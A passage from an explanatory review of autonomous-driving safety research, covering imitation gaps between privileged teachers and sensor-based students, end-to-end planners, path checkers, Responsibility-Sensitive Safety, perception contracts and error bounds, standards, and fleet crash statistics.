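| TransFuser v6 | Cameras, lidar and radar | 95.2 | 86.8% | 62 | 4.0 |

Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built PlanT 2.0, a neural network, to study planning failures. It helps explain the gap between teacher and student. Like TransFuser++, it learned from PDM-Lite, but its input is the true object list. It has no perception errors, so where it does worse than PDM-Lite, the shortfall comes from imperfect imitation.

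On Bench2Drive, the success rate falls by 8.5 percentage points from PDM-Lite to PlanT 2.0 and by another 16.5 from PlanT 2.0 to TransFuser++, so sensing seems to reduce success more than imitation does. On Town13, the score falls by 45 points at the first step and only 11 at the second, but PlanT 2.0 scores just 13.4 there, so the second drop could not have been much larger. Proportionally, the second drop is the larger one, a factor of 6.3 compared with 4.4 for the first. These comparisons separate the effects of imitation and sensing only roughly, because PlanT 2.0 and TransFuser++ differ in design as well as in input.

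TransFuser v6 drives from sensor data, yet it scores higher on Bench2Drive than PlanT 2.0, which is given the true state. PlanT 2.0's score is therefore not an upper limit for drivers that use sensor data.

Which of two drivers scores higher can also depend on the test scenes. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) paired 100 ordinary CARLA routes with altered versions containing, for example, unfamiliar obstacles or animals in place of pedestrians. On the ordinary routes, PlanT 2.0 scored 86.4 and TransFuser++ scored 80.8 on a combination of driving score and success rate. On the altered routes, PlanT 2.0 scored 64.8 and TransFuser++ scored 67.5. PlanT 2.0 still had the exact position of every object, but the responses it had learned for CARLA's standard scenes did not carry over to new ones.

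### What the gap between teacher and student mixes together

Perception errors and imperfect imitation both contribute to the gap, and so does the teacher's use of information the student cannot see. Suppose a teacher passes a parked van 100 times and brakes once, for a pedestrian hidden behind it. The student's images look the same every time, so it matches the teacher most often by always driving past. A student that learns to do this may hit the hidden pedestrian, even though the teacher never hits anyone.

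Giving the teacher exact speeds causes a similar problem. The teacher can calculate precisely when an oncoming car will arrive and turn across its path with very little room, but a student that copies the turn has only a rough estimate of the car's speed.

Nguyen and colleagues changed PDM-Lite to reduce both problems. Their version ignores road users outside the student's camera view, taking weather and time of day into account. It brakes for visible hazards nearby even when it forecasts no collision, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leaves more room for oncoming traffic when turning. The new teacher scored about the same as the old one. They then retrained TransFuser++ on the same amount of data from the new teacher, and went on to improve how the student receives its route:

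| Student | Longest6 v2 score | Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Teacher limited to what the student could sense | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Also a redesigned path planner | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Also three points along the route instead of one | 42.1 | 89.3 |

On Longest6 v2, these changes closed nearly 40% of the gap to PDM-Lite without giving the student better sensors, so a substantial part of the gap was not due to perception. Better sensors also helped in a later test with one version of TransFuser v6, where adding lidar to the cameras raised success on Bench2Drive from 79.5% to 85.6%. Nguyen and colleagues attribute most of the remaining gap to imitation, because small errors build up and the student never learned to recover from them.

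### A comparison without a teacher

In *Pictura*, Yin, Ramzi and colleagues (2026) trained each driver from scratch by reinforcement learning rather than imitation, in traffic made up of copies of itself. One driver, Alberti, received simple camera images. Another received a list taken from the true state, which left out other road users' speeds but included people and vehicles hidden from view.

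In medium traffic on CARLA's maps, Alberti had an at-fault collision rate of 0.060, against 0.037 for the driver with the list. It also ran red lights more often (0.058 against 0.009), perhaps because a traffic light covered only a few pixels of its image. But on road layouts from Waymo's recordings, Alberti did better, with a collision rate of 0.006 against 0.029. Yin and colleagues think this is because the images looked much the same on the new roads, while the distances in the list followed different patterns.

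They also tested blind corners, using a privileged driver that received exact speeds as well. In hundreds of paired runs, Alberti and this driver each took over the same car as it approached a corner that hid an oncoming vehicle. Alberti approached more slowly and was further from the vehicle when it came into view. At similar corners with nothing behind them, Alberti was just as cautious, but the privileged driver sped up, as decision theory predicts for a driver with the true state.

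Alberti's images were flat coloured shapes, with one colour used only for pedestrians. The experiment therefore captures the effect of blind spots and distance, but not the risk of mistaking a pedestrian for a signpost.

### End-to-end drivers and the missing object list

TransFuser v6 is an end-to-end driver, a single trained network that turns sensor data into a path. Geisslinger and colleagues' ethical planner could not simply replace part of such a network, because the planner needs each person's position, speed and mass, which an end-to-end network may never produce. The network may also output a single path instead of a set of candidates to compare.

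A researcher could still use an ethical penalty in training, such as one for putting too much risk on cyclists. Yin and colleagues' simulator used the true state to penalise collisions, while Alberti received only images, and the ethical penalty could work the same way. The trained driver would not need an object list, but nobody could check its reasons for a particular choice by reading the risks it had calculated.

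A partial remedy is to train the network to report objects as well as a path. In VeteranAD, an end-to-end driver that Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perception in Plan*, developed, the training error is a weighted sum:

L = λ₁·L_map + λ₂·L_objects + λ₃·L_path + λ₄·L_choice

The first two terms penalise mistakes in a map of the surroundings and in the boxes around other road users. The last two penalise a poor path and a poor choice among candidate paths. An engineer can inspect the boxes, and an ethical calculation could use them to get road users' positions.

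A driver can detect an object correctly and still plan a bad path. On one of the altered routes in *Fail2Drive*, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road but still planned to drive at full speed, which caused a collision. Conversely, in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues replaced all the camera images of an end-to-end driver called VAD with blanks. Its object detection failed completely, but its planned path hardly changed because it relied mostly on the car's own speed. This was an open-loop test on nuScenes, where the car is driving straight ahead in about 74% of the data.

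In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in Alpamayo-1.5, a network that writes out its reasoning before it produces a path. When they placed stationary obstacles in its lane in CARLA, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into them, even though a simple program could tell almost perfectly from the network's internal values whether an obstacle was there. In another test, they turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane. The share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 metres.

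Adding a term that pushed the path away from the obstacle cut the share of paths that hit it from 58.1% to 14.5%, without retraining the network. The term used the obstacle's exact position from the simulator, so this result depends on the assumption of reliable perception. At a separate set of locations, where 65.0% of paths had hit the obstacle, using the exact position reduced the share to 6.0%, and using an estimate of the position from the network's internal values reduced it to 11.7%. This suggests that the network already contained much of the needed information.

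A researcher studying the ethics of an end-to-end driver could therefore extract an accurate object list from it, use the list to calculate everyone's risk, and learn very little about why the car chose its path.

### Checking the path separately

Another remedy is to leave the end-to-end driver unchanged and check each path before the car follows it, as in *AutoAgent0* (2026). A separate detector builds a description of the scene, and a set of rules scores each proposed path on criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road and making progress. If no path passes, a language model picks a manoeuvre, such as waiting, reversing or going around an obstacle. The rules then check that manoeuvre too.

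The researchers added these parts one at a time to a driver called SparseDriveV2 and tested it on the Fail2Drive routes:

| Set-up | Success | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the rule-based check | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| Also with improved detections | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| Also with recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The full system, with the true state in place of its detections | 90.3% | 0.110 |

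The check alone prevented most collisions, but success fell slightly because the car often could only brake. Recovery manoeuvres got the car moving again but led to some extra collisions.

The last two rows isolate the effect of perception errors fairly well, because the driver, rules and manoeuvres are the same in both. Replacing the detections with the true state raised success by 6.9 percentage points. This difference reflects only errors in the checker's description of the scene, since SparseDriveV2 used camera images in both cases. If the true state included hidden road users, blind spots also account for part of the difference.

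The simulator also paused while the language model chose a manoeuvre, which took a median of about 4.2 seconds. A real car travelling at 50 km/h would cover 58 metres in that time. *AutoAgent0* acknowledges that the results do not show that the system could respond to an emergency in real time.

A checker is a natural place for an ethical rule, since it already compares paths using a list of objects. The rules in AutoAgent0 do not account for how a path divides risk between people. A designer could add a term for that, but it would still leave out anyone the checker's detector missed.

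The errors a checker can catch depend on where its information comes from. *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that uses the driver's own predictions about other road users. With VAD as the driver, it raised the Bench2Drive score from 42.3 to 55.9 and reduced collisions from 117 to 97. Comparing VAD with and without the checker was sensible, because *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) found that the benchmark's software distorts the route instructions by different amounts for different drivers. But this checker misses any pedestrian that VAD misses, whereas AutoAgent0's separate detector might detect them.

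Hu and colleagues' checker also considers only the most likely path for each road user. When they included every path with a probability of at least 0.1, the share of moments with no acceptable option rose from 11.2% to 22.6%, so they kept the simpler rule. The simpler rule keeps the car moving, but it ignores the unlikely cases that made braking worthwhile at the parked van.

### Drivers and moral tests that use words

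Some researchers test a language model's driving decisions by describing the scene in writing. A sentence such as "two pedestrians are crossing ahead" gives the model the same kind of information as an object list, so these researchers assume reliable perception as fully as those who use a simulator's true state. Yoldas and colleagues described pedestrians this way.

A car would have to produce the description of the scene from its own sensor data, and the description can be wrong. *Fail2Drive* tested SimLingo, a language-model driver with a front camera, with a group of pedestrians walking in its lane. SimLingo often described a car or cyclist that did not exist, and it collided in 87% of these tests.

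A picture may change a model's decision even when the model can read the facts correctly. In *Visual Distraction Undermines Moral Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same moral dilemmas in three forms: a short text, a caption the model had written from a picture of the scene, and the picture itself with the text of the dilemma printed in it.

In one experiment, acting would save between one and ten people and sacrifice between one and ten others. With text, LLaMA-3.2-90B chose to act about 10% of the time when this would save one person and sacrifice ten, and about 60% of the time when the numbers were reversed. With the picture, it acted 30% to 35% of the time regardless of the numbers. LLaVA-v1.6-34B rarely acted with text and nearly always did with the picture. Results with captions were mostly close to those with text, so the extra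 detail in the picture does not explain the change.

All six models could read the printed text accurately, so a failure to read the dilemma probably does not explain the effect. The effect was not universal. Gemini-2.5-flash was more consistent than most of the models, and a larger Qwen model was more consistent than a smaller one. The pictures looked like scenes from a simple video game, and the dilemmas were not specifically about driving. The study is therefore weak evidence about how a car would behave, but good evidence that a written moral test may not predict what the same model will do with an image.

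### How far simulated sensors differ from real ones

A driver that uses simulated cameras has to detect people itself, but the simulated images differ from real ones. Gerstenecker and colleagues call CARLA's simulation "pseudo-realistic" and do not claim that results from *Fail2Drive* transfer directly to real roads.

CARLA also reuses the same few object models, and drivers often train on the same kinds of scene used to test them. When Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the main warning sign from a construction site, TransFuser++'s combined score there fell from 33 to 0. They also blocked the road with a wall, usually one with a photograph of a road on it. The scores of the four best drivers they examined all fell from around 100 to 0, including that of TransFuser++, whose lidar could measure the distance to the wall. PlanT 2.0, which receives no images, also failed, so realistic images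 alone would not have fixed the problem.

Some newer simulators rebuild scenes from recordings of real streets, which makes the images more lifelike, though Zhang and colleagues, who developed VeteranAD, note that image quality is still limited. Objects added to these scenes may also look out of place. Cercola and colleagues allowed for this by stopping a vehicle that was already in the recording, at a spot it had passed through. Alpamayo-1.5 had to brake to avoid the stopped vehicle in 24 scenes, and hit it in 13 of them.

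Simulated images resemble real ones enough to be useful in training. When Nguyen and colleagues added CARLA images and object labels to the training data for a camera-only version of their driver, its score on a difficult test with real recordings rose from 28.3 to 31.4. The driver still needed real training data, and no version of it drove a real car.

None of these scores measures how often a detector would miss a pedestrian on a real street. A miss rate measured in CARLA could be too low, because the people in the test look like those in the training data. It could also be too high, if the detector learned from real images and the simulated ones differ too much from them.

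## Carrying a result over to a deployed car

A study that gave its planner exact input can still support a claim about a real car, but the researcher has to restate the result to say that the planner is safe as long as perception errors stay within a certain bound. Someone then has to find out how often the car's perception errors stay within that bound.

### From a condition to a limit

Suppose a planner is safe whenever the object list includes everyone within 50 metres and places each of them to within 30 centimetres. Over an hour of driving, the perception module either meets that requirement throughout or breaks it at some point, so:

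P(harm) ≤ P(harm while perception stays within its bound) + P(perception leaves its bound)

The inequality counts every break as if it led to harm, so it holds however badly the planner behaves with a faulty list.

Now suppose a proof or a very large test shows that the chance of harm within the bound is 10⁻⁹ per hour, and that perception leaves the bound in one hour out of 10,000. The limit on the chance of harm is then:

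10⁻⁹ + 10⁻⁴ = 0.000100001

This limit is almost exactly 10⁻⁴, or 100,000 times the figure for the planner. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the chance of a fatal accident at about 10⁻⁶ per hour of human driving. If "harm" means a death, the result guarantees only that the car is at most a hundred times as dangerous as a human driver. Making the planner a thousand times safer would lower the limit by about 0.001%, while halving the rate of perception failures would almost halve it.

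The real risk is probably far below the limit, because most breaks happen when nobody is in danger. If only one in a thousand led to harm, the total would be about 10⁻⁷. But that fraction depends on how the planner responds to a faulty list. A study with exact input provides no evidence about this, though a test with injected errors can provide some.

A failure rate that seems low per frame can also be high per hour of driving. At ten frames per second, a module processes 36,000 frames an hour. If it breaks the bound in one frame in a million and the breaks are scattered at random, about 3.5% of hours contain at least one. If the breaks come in runs of 100 frames, only about 0.036% of hours contain any, but each run lasts ten seconds and is much more likely to hurt somebody than a single-frame break.

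### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules under which they could prove that a car never causes a collision. They called it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. Its simplest rule sets the distance a car must keep from the car in front:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b_r) − v_f² / (2·b_f)

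Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car might accelerate at up to a during that time and will then brake at b_r or more, while the front car might brake at up to b_f. If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

If two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (67 mph), with a response time of half a second, a = 2, b_r = 6 and b_f = 8 metres per second squared, the rear car must stay at least 39.1 metres behind. If the gap becomes shorter, the rear car has to brake once its response time is over, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car which always does this never runs into the one ahead, provided the front car doesn't brake harder than b_f or reverse. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving*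 (2023) states the general form as a "conditional safety" lemma, under which a car that begins the prescribed response while the RSS condition holds will not collide.

The car has to check that condition with values from its own perception module. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) point out in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that RSS "simply assumes that distance is known". Suppose the module places the front car 5 metres too far away, so the rear car follows at 34.1 metres but calculates the distance as 39.1 metres, which the rule counts as safe. If the front car then brakes as hard as the rule allows for, and the rear car does no better than the rule's worst case, the rear car hits the front car at about 28 km/h. If the module misses the front car altogether, the software has no distance to check.

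Koopman and colleagues, one of whom worked at Mobileye's owner Intel, also found a gap in the planning half of the argument. The original formula compares where the two cars stop. If the rear car has better brakes, it can hit the front car before they stop, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. They added a condition to cover this case.

Even with perfect sensing, RSS guarantees only that the car will not be to blame for a crash, given certain assumptions about what other people can reasonably do. For example, the rules let the car assume that a person hidden behind a parked vehicle will not suddenly rush into its path. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values used in such assumptions. A child who runs out faster than the chosen speed has created what the paper classifies as an "unreasonable situation", and a car that hits the child may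 have followed every rule. An engineer who uses RSS in the inequality therefore can't enter zero for the chance of harm within the bound.

### Independent sensors and shared failures

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did consider sensing errors. They wanted fewer than one dangerous sensing mistake per 10⁹ hours, and calculated that testing this directly would require recording 3.3 million cars for a year. They propose instead building three separate subsystems from different technologies, and treating a situation as safe only if at least two of the three classify it as safe.

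Let each subsystem overlook a dangerous situation with probability at most p. Suppose any two of them overlook the same one with probability at most c·p², where c = 1 if their failures are independent. The car makes the mistake only when at least two subsystems do, and there are three possible pairs, so the chance is at most 3cp². False alarms add the same amount again:

P(dangerous sensing mistake) ≤ 6·c·p²

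With c = 1, a p of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ is enough to reach 10⁻⁹, so engineers could test each subsystem on roughly 10⁵ hours of data instead of 10⁹.

The saving depends on c staying small. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that radar copes with bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while a camera handles metal objects well but struggles in bad weather. They expect fog to make the camera miss things but the lidar report things that aren't there, and the calculation treats those errors separately.

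Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, tested whether neural networks fail independently. They gave networks different training data, designs and starting points, and had them classify small images such as handwritten characters. Even the most diverse networks had a correlation of about 0.60 between their errors. If two subsystems each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation r, the chance that both fail is p² + r·p·(1 − p). For p = 10⁻⁵:

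| Correlation between failures | Chance that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | about 1,000 times |
| 0.60 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | about 60,000 times |

The correlation of 0.60 was measured on small academic tasks, so it is not an estimate for a real camera and radar. Giving the networks input from different simulated sensors reduced the correlation, but not enough to deliver the promised reduction in test data. A special training method brought the average correlation down to zero, but made the individual networks less accurate. The middle row is more troubling for RSS because even a correlation of 0.01, which would be an excellent result in most engineering, makes a joint failure a thousand times more likely than it would be with zero correlation.

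Real cars also have faults that affect several sensors at once. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the examples of software that freezes or delays data before the car combines it and calibration errors that shift positions while every sensor still appears healthy. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles* (2020) argues that sensors with overlapping views are redundant but not independent, and proposes separate sensing channels, each able to keep the car driving safely if the other fails.

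### Margins that grow with uncertainty

A car can plan for a range of values around a measurement instead of assuming that the measurement is right. *PURSS* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) applies this to RSS. The perception module outputs a set of possible situations that contains the true one with a chosen level of confidence, and the planner may take only actions that are safe in all of them.

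In an example from Salay and colleagues' slides, the module measures the front car's speed as 30 metres per second with a standard deviation of 1. At 68% confidence the speed lies between 29 and 31, and at 95% between 28 and 32. The cautious choice is the lowest speed in the range, because a slower car stops in a shorter distance. With the same values as before, the required following distances are:

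| Lowest speed considered for the front car | Confidence | Required distance |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | Measurement taken as exact | 39.1 m |
| 29 m/s | 68% | 42.8 m |
| 28 m/s | 95% | 46.3 m |
| 24 m/s | All but one case in a billion | 59.3 m |

The last row goes beyond the slides and assumes that the errors follow a bell curve even six standard deviations from the average. Real detectors make large errors more often than a bell curve predicts, so the true requirement could be even longer.

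The same idea works for object classes. *Uncertainty-Centric Safety Assurance of ML-Based Perception for Automated Driving*, a set of slides by Czarnecki on this approach, separates the question of whether anything is blocking the lane from the question of what it is. The first answer can be wrong at most once in 10⁹, and the distance must be correct to 5 centimetres. Telling a moving vehicle from a fixed obstacle needs an error rate of only 10⁻⁴, and only for 90% of the time. When the module can't tell which it is, the car treats the object as whichever requires more caution, so a wrong label may delay the car but doesn't make it less safe.

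This also gives a test for which errors matter. Salay and colleagues compare the actions that are safe in the true situation with those that appear safe in the perceived one. As *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains, an error creates a risk only if it makes an unsafe action appear safe. Omitting a pedestrian usually does this, whereas placing one too close to the car usually makes some safe actions appear unsafe.

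A margin can't protect a person who is missing from the list. To cover that case, the set of possible situations would have to include some with an extra, undetected person, and the module would need a trustworthy probability for those situations. The review describes a related measure by Salay and others of how severe the consequences of a misperception could be, and notes that it had so far dealt with wrong classes and left missed objects and wrong positions for later work.

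Wider margins also make the car slower and more hesitant. Salay and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and leave the trade-off to future work. At 30 metres per second, a gap of 59 metres is nearly two seconds of driving, and on a busy motorway other drivers will move into it, forcing the car to drop back again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the extreme case, where the car assumes the vehicle ahead could stop instantly. The required distance in the example would then be 95 metres, and traffic could not flow normally. *Risk-Based Safety Envelopes for Autonomous Vehicles Under Perception Uncertainty* (Bernhard, Hart and colleagues, 2022) makes the choice explicit by setting a maximum probability that the margin is too small and calculating the margin from that limit.

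Fränzle and Hein (2024), in *Safer Than Perception*, start from the fact that acceptable accident rates are orders of magnitude below the error rates of any learned perception system, and observe that many perception errors don't change the decision. A car that must stop for people on a crossing needs to detect only one of them. But when a car is deciding whether to overtake, missing one motorcycle in the oncoming lane is enough to make the manoeuvre look safe. Fränzle and Hein rewrite such checks so that they depend less on any single detection but would still give the same answer if perception were perfect. The method keeps wrong approvals below a chosen rate and, within that limit, approves as many safe manoeuvres as possible, though the car still passes up some opportunities to overtake.

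### Perception contracts

A perception contract states the bound mathematically. For each true state x, the contract M lists the outputs that the perception module may produce. If a vehicle is really 40 metres ahead, for example, M might allow any reported distance from 36 to 44 metres. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the two conditions that a contract has to meet. Let R be a set of safe states, h the perception module, e the environment (such as the weather), g the controller, and f the rule that gives the next state:

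Conformance: h(x, e) is in M(x), for every x in R and every environment covered

Correctness: f(x, g(y)) is in R, for every x in R and every output y in M(x)

Correctness means that the controller keeps the car safe with any output the contract allows, and engineers can prove it without examining the detector. Conformance means that the detector stays within the contract, which engineers have to check with data if the detector is a neural network. In the inequality, correctness makes the chance of harm within the bound zero, leaving only the chance that the detector violates the contract.

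Miao and colleagues tested a simulated car in CARLA that had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. They combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. When given the true state, the car finished all 54 safely. When two neural networks detected the lane and the vehicle ahead instead, it finished only 9 safely, all in clear weather.

They then added a correction. From three hours of simulated driving, they trained another network to work backwards from a perception output to the range of true states that might have produced it. At each step, the controller acts as if the riskiest state in that range were the real one. This rescued 33 of the 45 failed scenarios, and those runs took on average 2.8% longer than with the true state. Dividing their results by controller gives:

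| Steering controller | Safe with the true state | Safe with learned perception | Safe with the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 9 of 18 |
| Stanley | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| Simple geometric steering | 18 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 18 of 18 |

The three controllers would have appeared equally safe in a test with exact input, but with corrected perception, one failed half the time and another never failed.

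In the logs of the 12 scenarios that the correction didn't fix, the true state had fallen outside the calculated range, which breaks the contract. On data held back from training, the true state was inside the range 91.2% of the time, but the safety theorem requires 100%. With the contract broken in almost 9% of cases, the inequality would give no useful limit for even a short drive, so the evidence that the correction works comes from the 54 simulated runs, not the theorem.

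Measurement-robust control barrier functions build a bound on perception error into the controller itself. An ordinary control barrier function is a quantity h that is positive while the system is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller may let h fall only at a limited rate, and that rate shrinks to zero as h does. If h is the distance d to a line the car must not cross, the rule might be:

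speed toward the line ≤ k × d

With k = 1 per second, a car 2 metres from the line may approach at up to 2 metres per second. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, tighten this rule when the estimate of the state may be wrong by up to ε. In the simple case it becomes:

speed toward the line ≤ k × (estimated d − ε)

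If the possible error ε is 0.4 metres, the limit at an estimated 2 metres falls to 1.6 metres per second. If ε is zero, the ordinary rule applies.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, simulated a Segway whose estimated position was always 0.4 metres behind its true one. With the ordinary rule, the Segway left the safe area after three seconds, while its estimated position was still inside. With the robust rule, both positions stayed inside. They also ran the robust rule on a real Segway that estimated its position with a stereo camera.

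The original theory assumes that each measurement corresponds to exactly one true state, so a perfect estimator could always recover it. Blind spots violate that assumption, because the sensors record the same thing whether or not a child is standing behind a parked van.

### Conditions that nobody sampled

However an engineer states the bound, someone has to measure how often the car violates it. If a test of N hours finds no violations, the true rate is below about 3/N per hour with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate below 10⁻⁴ per hour therefore takes about 30,000 hours without a violation, and confirming a rate below 10⁻⁹ takes about three billion.

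Someone also has to label the data, since a break is a difference between the module's output and the truth. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated what it would take to show directly, from labelled images, that a perception system meets a better-than-human target for deaths. Under their most favourable assumptions, the test would need 1.5 trillion images, which would cost 1.16 trillion euros to label, about a third of Germany's annual economic output. Automatic labelling would cut the cost, but the labelling system's errors would limit what the test could confirm.

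These figures apply only to driving that resembles the sample. If some real conditions are missing from the test, the limit needs another term:

P(perception leaves its bound) ≤ P(it does so in sampled conditions) + P(the car is in unsampled conditions)

Suppose 30,000 clean hours support an upper limit of 0.01% on the detector's hourly failure rate, but the test included no dense fog, and the car will spend 1% of its hours in fog. The detector might work well in fog, but the test provides no evidence that it does, so the limit has to allow for a failure in every foggy hour. That raises it to about 1%, a hundred times higher.

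*Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) sets out to identify the factors that influence a learned system's uncertainty, so that engineers can gather evidence on each. In his slides, Czarnecki suggests estimating a scene's difficulty from measurable factors such as distance, light, visibility and how much of an object is hidden. These measures help with difficulties that engineers have thought of. To handle others, the car would have to recognise that its input is unlike anything in its training data, and Czarnecki judged at the time that methods for doing so were far from useful in practice.

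The planner can also change what the sensors record, because blind spots depend on the car's path. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose testing perception on recordings of human driving, arguing that any reasonable driving policy has only a minor effect on the sensor data. If so, engineers could update the planner without repeating the perception tests. But a bound confirmed on human driving may not hold for a planner that passes closer to parked vehicles than people do.

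Koopman and colleagues suggest dividing the car's operating conditions into many small regions, such as dry level roads or icy hills, and proving safety within each. Each proof can use parameters that suit its region, so the car doesn't have to drive everywhere as if on ice. It remains uncertain whether the car has correctly identified the region it is in. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) instead pairs learned perception with a simpler safety layer that engineers can verify, and relies on that layer when the perception network fails. It does this because a network's estimate of its own uncertainty comes with no firm guarantee.

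### What standards and regulators ask for

The main standards ask developers to consider perception errors, but none sets a general limit on how often a car may miss a pedestrian.

IEEE 2846, published in 2022, is the closest to RSS. It lists the assumptions that a safety model must make about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake, and leaves the numerical values open. It does not specify how accurately the car must sense other road users.

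ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, including those caused by a sensor or detector that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Koopman and colleagues describe how the standard divides scenarios into four sets: known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Developers have to reduce the known unsafe set and search for unknown unsafe scenarios. Dense fog in the earlier example belongs to an unknown set until somebody tests it.

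ISO 34502 describes how to build test scenarios and sorts their difficulties into perception, traffic and vehicle control. Perception disturbances include dirt on a sensor, glare and objects that reflect poorly. A test that gives the driving system the true state of its surroundings can cover the traffic difficulties but leaves out the perception ones. The standard covers limited-access highways, not streets with pedestrians and parked vans.

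UL 4600 requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A planner study with exact input could serve as evidence in a safety case if other evidence supports its assumption about perception. The standard also calls for developers to keep checking their assumptions after release. If a safety case assumes that perception error exceeds its bound no more than once in 10,000 hours, the company should count how often that happens on the road. Menon and Alexander, in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles*, propose a similar ethics assurance case, in which developers state how they intend to balance risks between people and trace that intention to design requirements.

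UN Regulation 157 has covered automated lane keeping since 2021, but only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, which scheduled a vote for June. The draft would require manufacturers to have a safety case and a system for managing safety, and it combines audits with track tests, road tests and monitoring of cars in use.

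### Evidence from whole fleets

Crash statistics need no bounds because they measure the left side of the inequality directly. Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in November. That figure already includes the effects of any missed detections, late tracks and blind spots on those miles. It is strong evidence that Waymo's perception and planning, working together, result in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have in the places and conditions where its cars drove.

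Fleet data can also show how pessimistic a conditional limit is. At an average of 15 mph, a fleet takes 18 million hours to drive 270 million miles. If perception left its bound once in 10,000 hours, that would have happened about 1,800 times. A company that had counted these events and the injuries could work out how many of the events were harmless.

Deaths are too rare to analyse in the same way. At the German rate of 4 deaths per billion kilometres cited by Gottschalk and colleagues, 270 million miles of human driving would result in about two deaths. Serious perception failures in unusual conditions may be even rarer. The figures also don't establish how the cars would perform on roads where they did not drive, or with software that Waymo has changed since.

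A fleet's total harm doesn't show how much is due to the planner and how much to the perception module. In the earlier comparison, planner A with a miss rate of 0.5% caused as much harm as planner B with perfect perception. An investigator couldn't distinguish those two cars from crash records alone, though their makers would need to improve different components.

It is even harder to attribute a fall in injuries to an ethical rule. Menon and Alexander point out that total deaths don't show how the deaths are distributed, and that driverless cars could reduce overall risk while transferring risk from one group to another. Suppose, for example, that over some distance human drivers injure 90 people in vehicles and 10 on foot or on bicycles, while driverless cars injure 6 and 12. The total falls by 82%, but injuries to people outside vehicles rise by 20%. Waymo's earlier breakdowns showed fewer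 injuries to pedestrians and cyclists too, but such a fall could come from better night vision, lower speeds or easier streets, without any rule about how to share risk.

To measure the effect of a rule, a company would have to run two fleets with the same sensors and perception software, on the same streets, and use the rule in only one. If pedestrian injury crashes happened once in ten million miles and the rule prevented a fifth of them, each fleet would have to drive about 3.5 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of significance. Together, the fleets would have to drive 26 times the distance in Waymo's analysis.
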